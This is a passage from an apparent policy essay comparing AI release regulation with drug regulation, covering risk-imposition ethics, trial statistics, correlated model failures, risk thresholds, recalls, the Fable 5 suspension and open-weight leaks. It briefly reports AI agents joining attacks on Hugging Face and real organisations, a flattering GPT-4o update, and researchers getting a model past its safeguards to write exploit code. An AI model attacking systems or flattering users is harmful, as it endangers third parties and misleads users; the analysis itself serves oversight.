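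Konnoth generally recommends milder measures for harm to third parties than for harm to patients, partly because third-party harm is less certain and further from the FDA's expertise. An AI regulator that followed this advice would be most lenient about cyberattacks and epidemics, which are the main reasons people want approval. It would also have less information about the risks than a drug regulator does. Carpenter and Ezell note that even when a biological product's risks can spread from person to person, infectious disease specialists often know many of the warning signs.

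### When it is fair to impose a risk

Philosophers disagree about when people may impose risks on others without their consent. One answer is to add up everyone's expected gains and losses and go ahead if the total is positive. The example of the two opioid death tolls follows this reasoning. One advantage is that it counts people who suffer when a regulator refuses approval, such as patients waiting for a treatment that a model might have helped to find. But the total can be positive even if one group takes nearly all the risk and another gets nearly all the gain. The National Academies warned that the best opioid policy for the country as a whole might create unacceptable problems in places with established trafficking routes or high unemployment.

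The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the individual instead. In a 2003 paper, he argued that everyone has a moral claim against being exposed to risk by other people, but that this claim can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this test because most people endangered by other people's cars also travel by road or buy goods delivered by road. For an AI model to meet it, the developer would need to show that people like the hospital patient benefit overall, which is harder than showing that society does.

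Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They compare the complaints of individual people without adding them together, so small conveniences for millions can't outweigh one person's death. They disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the risk of harm beforehand or by the harm that results.

Suppose a model makes life slightly more convenient for every American but raises each person's chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. That is less than a tenth of the average American's risk of dying on the roads, so beforehand nobody has much of a complaint. In a country of 340 million, however, about 3,400 people would die, and no convenience could compensate them for that. Judging such a risk by each person's odds makes it rather easy to justify, even before considering that the deaths could all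 come at once. But if we judged risks by their outcomes instead, we would have to rule out much of ordinary life, including most driving.

Others care more about who made the decision. People who lose a vote still have some reason to accept the resulting law, because they had a say and can try to change it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, applies this idea to the failure rate a system must stay below, arguing that society has to set the rate publicly before testing begins and can't leave it to the developer. This seems right, since tests can estimate how often a system fails but can't determine how much failure other people should have to accept. But a vote doesn't make every risk fair, because a majority can choose to endanger a minority, and children can't vote. Hansson's test is therefore still useful for judging what a legislature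 decides.

### Cars, power plants and laboratories

Many familiar activities also endanger people who haven't agreed to them. Drivers kill more than 7,000 pedestrians a year in the United States, power plants pollute their neighbours' air, and some laboratories keep deadly viruses in the middle of cities. Society allows these activities, so someone could fairly ask why AI developers should need anyone's consent.

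Drivers, power companies and laboratories shouldn't need the consent of everyone they put at risk. If each bystander had a veto, a single objector could stop a developer from releasing something useful to millions of people. But those who create the risk don't get to decide alone how much danger is acceptable. Governments license drivers and usually make them carry insurance to pay people they injure. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a goal that, for people living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Boston University finished building a high-security laboratory in 2008, but neighbours went to court and officials required more safety studies, and work on the most dangerous pathogens didn't start for about ten years.

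AI has much less public control of this kind. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 companies at a May 2024 summit in Seoul committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define such thresholds before the next summit, in France. That summit's closing statement contained none. Under the companies' commitment, each developer chooses how much danger to impose on everyone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to get developers to apply these criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

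Compensation is also less developed for AI than for medicines. Lawsuits help control how people use medicines, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that similar arrangements for AI are at an early stage. An injured bystander might be unable to find out which model an attacker used.

### Who should decide on a release

Developers can reasonably decide which ordinary errors to tolerate, provided they tell users honestly about them and users can go elsewhere. But they should not set the limit for severe risks to bystanders. A developer earns money from a release while bystanders bear much of the danger, which gives it a reason to underestimate the risk. A legislature should set the limit itself or give the job to a public agency, under rules that people can read and challenge. The developer and outside testers would supply the evidence, and the agency would decide whether the model stayed within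 the limit.

The voluntary American arrangement of 2026 falls well short of this. Even when officials manage to delay a model, people can't tell how much risk those officials were willing to accept on the public's behalf.

An agency could borrow from the rules for emergency trials. Before a major release, it could publish a summary of the expected benefits and dangers and consult the groups most exposed to attack, such as hospitals and water companies. An independent committee could monitor harm after the release and report its findings. Consultation isn't the same as consent, because the agency might still approve a model that hospitals opposed. But it would have to answer their objections in public, and hospitals would have time to prepare.

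The agency should have to explain its refusals too. If it holds back a model that would have sped up cancer research, some patients may die waiting, and they didn't consent to the delay. Many philosophers think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. That would justify some extra caution about releases, but nearly everyone would still give the patients' interests some weight.

National law can't fully solve the problem, because a model released in the United States can harm people in Brazil, who have no vote in American elections. Carpenter and Ezell expect agreement between countries to matter far more for AI than for medicines, since the risks spread so easily. Brazil can block sales of a drug approved in the United States, but it can't stop a cyberattack by refusing to approve the model behind it.

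## Rare side effects and single catastrophes

An agency that limits how much danger the public must accept also has to estimate that danger. Drug regulators do this mainly by counting injuries and deaths, both in trials and after a drug goes on sale, and they approve many drugs that will kill a few patients. Counting is little help with an AI disaster that has never happened and might kill a million people the first time.

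### Why regulators accept some deaths

Penicillin has saved many millions of lives, but a small number of patients die of an allergic reaction to it. Doctors ask about allergies before prescribing it, but some patients don't know they are allergic. If a regulator banned penicillin to prevent those deaths, far more people would die of infections.

The more good a drug does, the more uncertainty the FDA accepts about its risks, so a drug for a deadly disease with no other treatment can reach patients after fairly small trials. For long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening, the FDA generally recommends that 1,500 people take the drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. It acknowledges in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) that no set of trials could be large enough to reveal every danger.

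*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 new medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023 and counted how many people had taken each one before approval. The median was 333 people for medicines that treat rare diseases and 1,787 for the rest. Vaccines, which mostly go to healthy people, had a median of 9,772.

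### The rule of three

Suppose a drug kills a proportion *p* of the people who take it. The chance that it kills none of the *n* patients in a trial is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the *p* at which this chance is 5%, because a trial would be very likely to reveal any larger risk. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact value, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For trials of more than about 30 people, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

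Under the rule of three, if none of *n* patients suffers a certain harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients without a death therefore excludes only risks of death above about 1 in 1,000, and one of 333 patients excludes only those above about 1 in 110. A drug that kills 1 in 10,000 patients has a 74% chance of killing nobody in a trial of 3,000. Excluding a risk that small would take about 30,000 patients.

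Even these limits hold only if researchers would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long they looked before giving much weight to a count of zero. A harm is harder to detect when it also occurs in people who don't take the drug, because researchers then have to detect a difference between two rates.

### The withdrawal of RotaShield

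RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. Across 27 trials of rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 given a placebo had developed intussusception, a blockage caused by one part of the bowel folding into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the RotaShield trials weren't designed to assess this risk. The label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and health officials asked doctors to report cases.

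Between December 1998 and early June 1999, the national reporting system received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the previous eight years, it had received four after all other vaccines. By 7 July there were 15 reports. All 15 infants recovered, though eight needed surgery.

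The number of reports alone was weak evidence against the vaccine. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have had a blockage by chance in the week after a dose. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and 12 of the 15 infants reported had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Two other sets of data, both too small to be conclusive, also suggested a link. On 16 July, in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, CDC recommended postponing vaccination, although it had not yet established that the vaccine caused the blockages.

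Larger studies then found that vaccinated infants were at least 30 times as likely as others to have a blockage three to seven days after the first dose. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Reports of earlier cases kept arriving and reached 112 by the end of the year, but the CDC found none among infants vaccinated after 16 July.

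Officials could correct the mistake because the first cases were few and treatable, and came soon after vaccination. They would have had more trouble with a harm that took years to appear.

The withdrawal also delayed efforts against rotavirus around the world, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*. Rotavirus killed only 20 to 40 American children a year, but it killed an estimated 600,000 worldwide. If every baby born in a year, about 130 million at the time, had received RotaShield and every extra blockage had been fatal, the vaccine would have killed roughly 12,000 to 26,000. It might have worked less well in poor countries than in the American trials, but it would probably still have saved many more children than it killed.

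Manufacturers tested the next vaccines on far more children, including 71,725 infants in one trial (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*). The new trials ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but later use in some countries revealed one or two extra blockages per 100,000 infants, according to *Childhood Intussusception*. The World Health Organization still recommended the vaccines because they prevented far more illness than they caused.

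### Two risks with the same average

Suppose a drug kills 1 in 10,000 of the people who take it, and a million people take it every year. On average, it kills 100 people a year. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 10, so in most years between 80 and 120 people die.

Now suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills a million people. Nobody has measured such a probability, and this one is chosen so that the expected toll is again 100 deaths a year. The standard deviation, however, is 1,000,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 10,000 deaths.

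| | Drug | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | About 10 | About 10,000 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | Practically zero | 99.99% |
| Deaths in the first fatal event | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The averages stay equal only if nobody acts on what happens. If a regulator took a year to notice the drug's victims and withdraw it, the drug would kill about 100 people instead of 1,000 over a decade. The model's expected toll over the decade would still be about 1,000. There is a 99.9% chance that nothing would happen in that time to prompt a withdrawal, and if a catastrophe did happen, it would kill a million people before the regulator could withdraw the model.

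A long run without a disaster is also weak evidence that the model is safe. The rule of three applies to years as well as to patients, so excluding a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 by experience alone would take about 30,000 years without an event, during which the model and the world around it would have to stay much the same. Combining the records of thirty similar models in use for ten years would provide only 300 model-years, enough to exclude only a yearly risk above 1%.

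### When every copy can fail together

The drug calculation treats each patient separately, which is usually reasonable because one patient's allergic reaction doesn't make the next patient's more likely. A contaminated batch is an exception. American officials linked contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, to dozens of deaths in 2007 and 2008.

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so whatever makes one copy fail will probably make many others fail too. This is called correlated failure, and it also happens with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals around the world had to cancel flights and appointments. If the computers had failed independently over several years, there would have been little disruption.

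Correlation also makes test results less informative. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* combined three trials in which children received fluoride varnish several times and none had a treatment-related harm. A child who tolerates the first application will probably tolerate the fourth, so the researchers adjusted the rule of three for several possible degrees of correlation. If a child always reacts the same way, four applications provide no more evidence than one.

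A standard adjustment for correlated observations divides their number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of related observations and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. Suppose testers hold a million conversations with a model under the same conditions, and the correlation is only 0.01. Those conversations provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. If testers saw no failures, they could rule out failure rates above roughly 3%, whereas ignoring the correlation would have suggested a limit of 3 in a million. They would learn more from fewer conversations under more varied conditions.

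Copies of a model can behave differently even though their weights are identical, because each works from its own instructions and history. In July's attack on Hugging Face, some agents joined in and others refused on ethical grounds. A developer can also make simultaneous failure less likely by releasing a model to a small share of users first, or by using another company's model to monitor it. The second method is less reliable than it looks, because companies train their models on much of the same text using similar techniques.

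### Evidence other than a body count

Regulators can learn something from near misses, events that could have become disasters but didn't. The break-ins of 2026 were arguably near misses, since agents attacked real organisations and did only modest damage. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so people can count them and see whether precautions make them rarer.

It is hard to work out how many near misses correspond to one disaster. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator, proposed that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Later researchers have disputed that any such ratio holds across industries. There has not been even one AI catastrophe from which to calculate a ratio. Reporting to public databases of AI incidents is voluntary, so a rise in reported near misses may mean only that companies have become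 more honest.

Causal models, another source of evidence, break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure to its possible results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes an attempt to model nine kinds of cyberattack in a similar way. The researchers started with what attackers achieve without AI, then used benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate how much AI would change each step.

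Small errors in these models multiply. If a disaster requires four independent safeguards to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing, the risk is 1 in 10,000. If each safeguard's true chance of failing is 20%, the risk is 16 times as high. If a single flaw defeats two of the safeguards, the risk is ten times the original estimate. Such a shared flaw could easily occur when a developer uses copies of one AI model both to do the work and to check it.

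A causal model can also leave out the accident that occurs. In 1975 an American government study put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island, when the country's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of only several hundred years. One accident doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but an accident that early would have been unlikely if the estimate were right. Engineers at least knew how often pumps and valves failed, whereas an AI model has no parts with known failure rates.

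When there is too little data to estimate a risk, regulators can ask experts for probabilities. Experts can combine evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, but they disagree widely about AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly changed. A good record of forecasting elections or oil prices doesn't show that someone can judge the risk of extinction, and no one will learn which group was closer in time for regulators to use the answer.

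### Limits on estimated risk

A regulator could combine all this evidence into an estimate and compare it with a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Confirming that by experience would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, so manufacturers rely on component tests and causal models.

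A threshold meant to prevent catastrophes has to limit the probability of large events as well as each person's risk. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million per plant per year. The AI model with an expected toll of 100 would meet that threshold in a country of 340 million, since each person's risk would be 1 in 3.4 million. But British regulators also have a target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, set at a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 100,000 at any site. The AI model's chance of killing that many people would be ten times the target.

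Risk thresholds require someone to state openly how much danger is acceptable, and they make it harder for a developer to move the limit after seeing the results. But a strict limit's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the estimate that a regulator compares with it, and the limit gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do without stronger safeguards. Developers would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure abilities more easily than risk.

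This advice from 2024 still seems right. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers mostly used capability thresholds and often left no margin for errors in testing. It also warned that such thresholds can neglect factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it. A level of hacking ability that was tolerable last year may not be after a criminal group has started using AI on a large scale.

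### Objections to planning for the worst

Critics object that these estimates are speculative. A yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 gives an expected toll of 100 deaths, while 1 in a million gives one. No available evidence shows which probability is closer to the truth. Anyone free to imagine any disaster can also justify nearly any rule. For example, a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths, which would make it eight times as bad as the drug.

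Carpenter and Ezell cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein when they warn against regulating by the most frightening scenario. Sunstein has defended precautions against catastrophes, but he objects to counting only the danger a precaution prevents and ignoring the dangers it may create. With RotaShield, for example, American officials' caution was reasonable for American infants, who rarely died of rotavirus, but it probably caused deaths elsewhere.

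People who raise these objections are right that we know little about the risk, but that also means we can't conclude from experience that the yearly risk is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 10,000. A regulator that ignored every danger it couldn't estimate precisely would in effect treat those dangers as having zero probability.

A better approach is to ask which precautions would be worthwhile across the whole range of plausible estimates. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of the event that kills a million people. If the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, the measure saves an average of 50 lives a year. If the risk is 1 in a million, it saves half a life. American transport officials have recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million, which would make the measure worth between $6.5 million and $650 million a year. Isolating test networks properly might well cost less than $6.5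 million a year. Delaying a major model for a year would probably cost more than $650 million, so a regulator would need specific evidence about that model, such as a dangerous test result, to justify the delay.

### Harms that regulators can count

Many AI harms are common enough to measure with the statistics ordinarily used for drugs. Bad advice to vulnerable people is probably the clearest case. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If clinicians reviewed a random sample of 3,000 of these conversations and found no dangerous reply, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. That could still mean 1,000 dangerous replies a week, so a regulator would want a much larger sample.

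Researchers would also have to find out how often a dangerous reply leads to injury. Some people with suicidal thoughts will harm themselves whatever a chatbot tells them, just as some infants would have had a blocked bowel without RotaShield. A developer could give a new version to a random half of its users and compare how often each version gives dangerous replies. With consent and proper care, researchers could then track what happened to some of those users.

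Faults like these can also affect many users at once, as when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. But OpenAI noticed that fault within days and was able to restore the earlier version.

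## Recalling a model that has been copied

OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. A developer can't replace copies of a model's weights that other people have downloaded or stolen. Drug regulators rely on being able to withdraw a medicine that turns out badly, which lets them approve some drugs on less evidence. An AI regulator could safely approve a model on less evidence only if someone could withdraw it later.

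### How a drug leaves the market

A drug recall usually removes faulty stock, such as a contaminated batch, while the drug stays approved. Withdrawing approval makes it illegal to ship the drug at all.

FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* divides recalls into three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a minor labelling error. Class I recalls generally extend to patients, Class II to pharmacies and other retailers, and Class III only to wholesalers, according to FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry*. The agency warns that stopping a medicine can sometimes harm a patient more than continuing to take recalled stock.

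Most drug recalls are formally voluntary. The FDA can order a recall of a controlled substance, such as an opioid, but can only request recalls of other drugs. The director of its drug centre told a House hearing that the agency lacked a general power to order recalls, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group. The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March, would extend the power to all drugs. Companies usually comply with the FDA's requests anyway, partly because it can issue public warnings and go to court to seize the stock.

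To withdraw approval under section 505(e) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA must notify the company and offer it a hearing. eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* lists the grounds, which include a false statement in the application and new evidence that the drug is unsafe or doesn't work. That evidence may come from test methods that didn't exist when the FDA approved the drug. An AI regulator would need the same rule. The FDA can also ask the company to waive its hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. If the company agrees, the agency publishes a summary of both sides' views.

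A contested withdrawal can take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. A later trial failed to confirm that it helped, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer requested a hearing, held in October 2022, and the FDA announced its final decision to withdraw approval the following April. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had offered to wind down sales over several months so that women could finish treatment, but the FDA insisted on an immediate end. During the dispute, Congress gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals.

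The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, and the company gets an expedited hearing afterwards. The government appears to have used this power only once, in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Even then, patients had about 90 days to change treatment.

### Leftover pills and leftover weights

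The Makena decision did not remove the stock that the company had already shipped. Such stock usually matters less each month, because patients use some of it and the rest expires. Federal rules in the eCFR require most medicines to carry an expiry date based on stability tests. Manufacturers must also be able to trace each lot. A patient can compare the lot number on a package with a recall notice, and pharmacies record who received a prescription. Someone who wants to keep selling a banned drug has to make more of it, and every batch takes ingredients, equipment and money.

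Model weights have none of these limits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing, and the thousandth copy works as well as the first. Weights don't expire, and people can run them at home or on a rented server without a pharmacist or anyone else knowing. The copies also have no lot numbers that investigators could use to trace them.

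An old model can still become less dangerous as the world changes. If it is good at attacking one version of a program, that skill loses much of its value once everyone has installed the patch. But new scaffolds can make the same weights more capable, and a model's knowledge of how to grow a virus stays useful as long as the virus's biology stays the same.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government imposed something close to an emergency drug suspension on a hosted model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for trusted organisations. It received an order from the Commerce Department that Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no specific details about the concern.

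The order used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could no longer give foreign nationals access to either model without permission, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

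Officials had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Three less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order shut off a hosted model for something anyone could do with a downloaded one.

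Anthropic's executives then negotiated privately with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and other officials. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, with a new classifier to block the reported technique. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

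Lutnick wrote in a post, reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026), that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" was an odd word to use, because the model had already been on sale, no statute set a test for it to pass, and the June executive order had disclaimed any power to clear models before release.

The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, which is faster than any drug recall. It helped that Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was mistaken and that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had stolen the weights.

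### What the shutdown cost

Customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 instead, much as patients can return to an older medicine, but anyone who needed Fable 5's extra ability had to wait almost three weeks. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also cut off the organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software. Some of them regained access after two weeks. Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including its foreign partners, when the controls ended.

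Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been out for only three days. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had built into their record systems a year earlier would be far more disruptive. A regulator would need to give users something like the 90 days that phenformin patients had, at least if those users posed no danger. It could also require businesses in critical services to have a second model ready.

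The order also affected other companies. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. Critics seem to have exaggerated when they argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, since Anthropic could keep developing its next model while customers were locked out of this one. It may have lost some of those customers permanently, though.

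### Why critics called it arbitrary

The Cato Institute objected that there was no known standard for release and that the government gave its evidence verbally, published no expert assessment and offered no appeal. Cato dislikes drug-style approval for AI, but it thought the government's approach was in some ways worse, because the FDA has to follow an established process and give technical reasons.

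Others doubted the administration's motive. It was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether officials were punishing the company or were extremely worried about national security. He pointed out that the same administration was willing to let China buy advanced AI chips. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic. He thought it had advertised its models as weapons and shouldn't have been surprised when the government treated them that way.

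The speed of the order is easier to defend than the rest of it. Officials had heard that someone could get past the safeguards on a very capable model, and they couldn't know at first how serious the fault was. Suspending a hosted model is reversible, so if the alarm is false, users lose access for some weeks, while waiting for proof might allow an attack. Drug law allows immediate suspension for the same reason when a hazard is imminent, but it requires prompt notice and a hearing for the company. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately, provided they gave written reasons within a few days and an independent body reviewed the decision within a few weeks.

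### After the weights are public

In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft posted the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then took them down about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and they posted new copies, so the recall failed even though the developer acted quickly.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could have done more. They can remove every copy they find, which keeps a model from people who won't search for long. File-sharing networks have no owner who can remove copies. A site can recognise an identical file by its digital fingerprint, but even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint.

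Cloud companies have some influence over the use of the largest models, because running a trillion weights at a useful speed takes a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and most people would rent one. These companies could stop offering a recalled model as a ready-made service, but a customer who rents a bare server can load almost any file onto it, and the company doesn't normally check what is loaded. Compressed versions need less hardware, and small models run on a laptop.

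Licences help even less. The Apache licence, which many open-weight developers use, grants permission irrevocably. Other licences let the developer end the rights of anyone who breaks the terms, which matters to a company with lawyers and assets but not to a criminal. (Legal responsibility gets more complicated once somebody has modified the weights.)

Governments could make it a crime to possess certain models. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to do this for models designed to produce sexual images of children. Such a law lets the police prosecute someone who has the file, but they will often find it only after seizing a computer for another reason. Girnus noted that earlier American attempts to control the spread of software, such as the 1990s restrictions on strong encryption, had generally failed.

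Together these measures could work fairly well against a fault that harms ordinary users, such as flattery or bad medical advice. Most people use open-weight models through an app or a business, and reputable businesses would switch to a repaired version. The measures would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker who wants the dangerous version can keep it.

Theft can put a hosted model in the same position. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown notices didn't stop people from sharing them. A thief might instead keep the weights private, and the developer could then shut down its own service without knowing that another copy was running.

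A regulator has even less power over a foreign release. The United States can't order a Chinese developer to take down weights posted in China, and by the time diplomats persuaded it to, people around the world would have copies.

### The European Commission's recall power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

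The Commission can evaluate a model itself before it acts, and can begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers to reduce the risk. If the developer of one of the most capable models makes suitable commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. Anthropic made similar promises to Lutnick, but they ended a private negotiation under a law written for exports. European courts can review the Commission's decisions, so a developer in Anthropic's position would have a clearer way to object.

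For a hosted model, the power should work much as the American order did, but with less disruption to other users, because a company can block European accounts by location and billing address far more easily than it can check every user's nationality. For an open-weight model, the Commission could make the developer delete its own copies and ask hosting sites to remove theirs. National authorities could also act against businesses that kept using the model in their products. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back from those who deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Even under threat of a large fine, a developer can't do any of these with weights on other people's computers.

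### How much more proof an irreversible release needs

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability its testers missed, and that criminals would use this ability to do $10 million of damage a month. If the model is hosted and the developer withdraws it after one month, the expected damage is $500,000. If the weights are public and remain useful to criminals for three years, the expected damage is $18 million. To bring that down to $500,000, the regulator would need enough evidence to lower its estimate of the chance of a missed ability from 5% to about 0.14%.

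This comparison assumes that criminals would have no substitute. If other developers were going to publish an equally capable model in six months, releasing this one would add about six months of damage, or $3 million, and the tolerable chance of a missed ability would rise to about 0.8%. An open-weight model that is no more capable than those already available adds very little damage. Extra proof is therefore most justified for weights that would make an ability publicly available for the first time.

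How long a substitute takes to arrive depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at between 5 and 22 months, depending on the benchmark. A year later it estimated an average lag of about three months on its general capability index. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber abilities. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported that, just as the Fable 5 ban ended, a Chinese model matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks. Such scores may overstate what open models can do, since some developers train heavily for the tests, so the lag in real work could be longer.

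A short lag between hosted models and downloadable equivalents weakens the case against any one open release, but it also limits what recalling a hosted model can achieve. If the government had kept Fable 5 off the market for a year, criminals could probably have downloaded a similar model before the year ended. Regulators also have to be careful with the argument that someone else will soon publish an equivalent model, because if every developer relies on it, dangerous abilities will become public sooner than if each had waited.

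Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which the developers of hosted models rarely allow, and competition lowers prices. The Fable 5 order strengthened another argument for open weights, because customers in Europe and Asia lost a product in one evening through the decision of a government they hadn't elected. A company with its own copy of the weights can't be cut off this way, because the developer can't recall the model, though this protects criminal users as well.

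In 2024 the US Commerce Department reviewed these benefits and risks and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but none of them could attack software the way Mythos Preview can.

It would probably be best for regulators to leave most open-weight models alone and require more evidence only for those near the limit for a severe harm. Developers would need to test those models without safeguards and after fine-tuning, because some of the people who download them will remove the safeguards and fine-tune them. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months, when it could still withdraw the model if something went wrong. Accelerated approval, which let Makena onto the market before its benefit was certain, makes sense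 only when a regulator can reverse it, so it could suit hosted models but not the release of weights.

Even the strictest American or European rule would not bind a developer in a country without such a rule, and it might push users towards that developer's models. Delay is still useful if the countries with the rule also have the most capable models. A six-month delay is long enough to repair many of the software flaws that a model could exploit, but probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, so it would protect people more from cyberattacks than from engineered diseases.

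## Generic drugs, compounding and modified open-weight models

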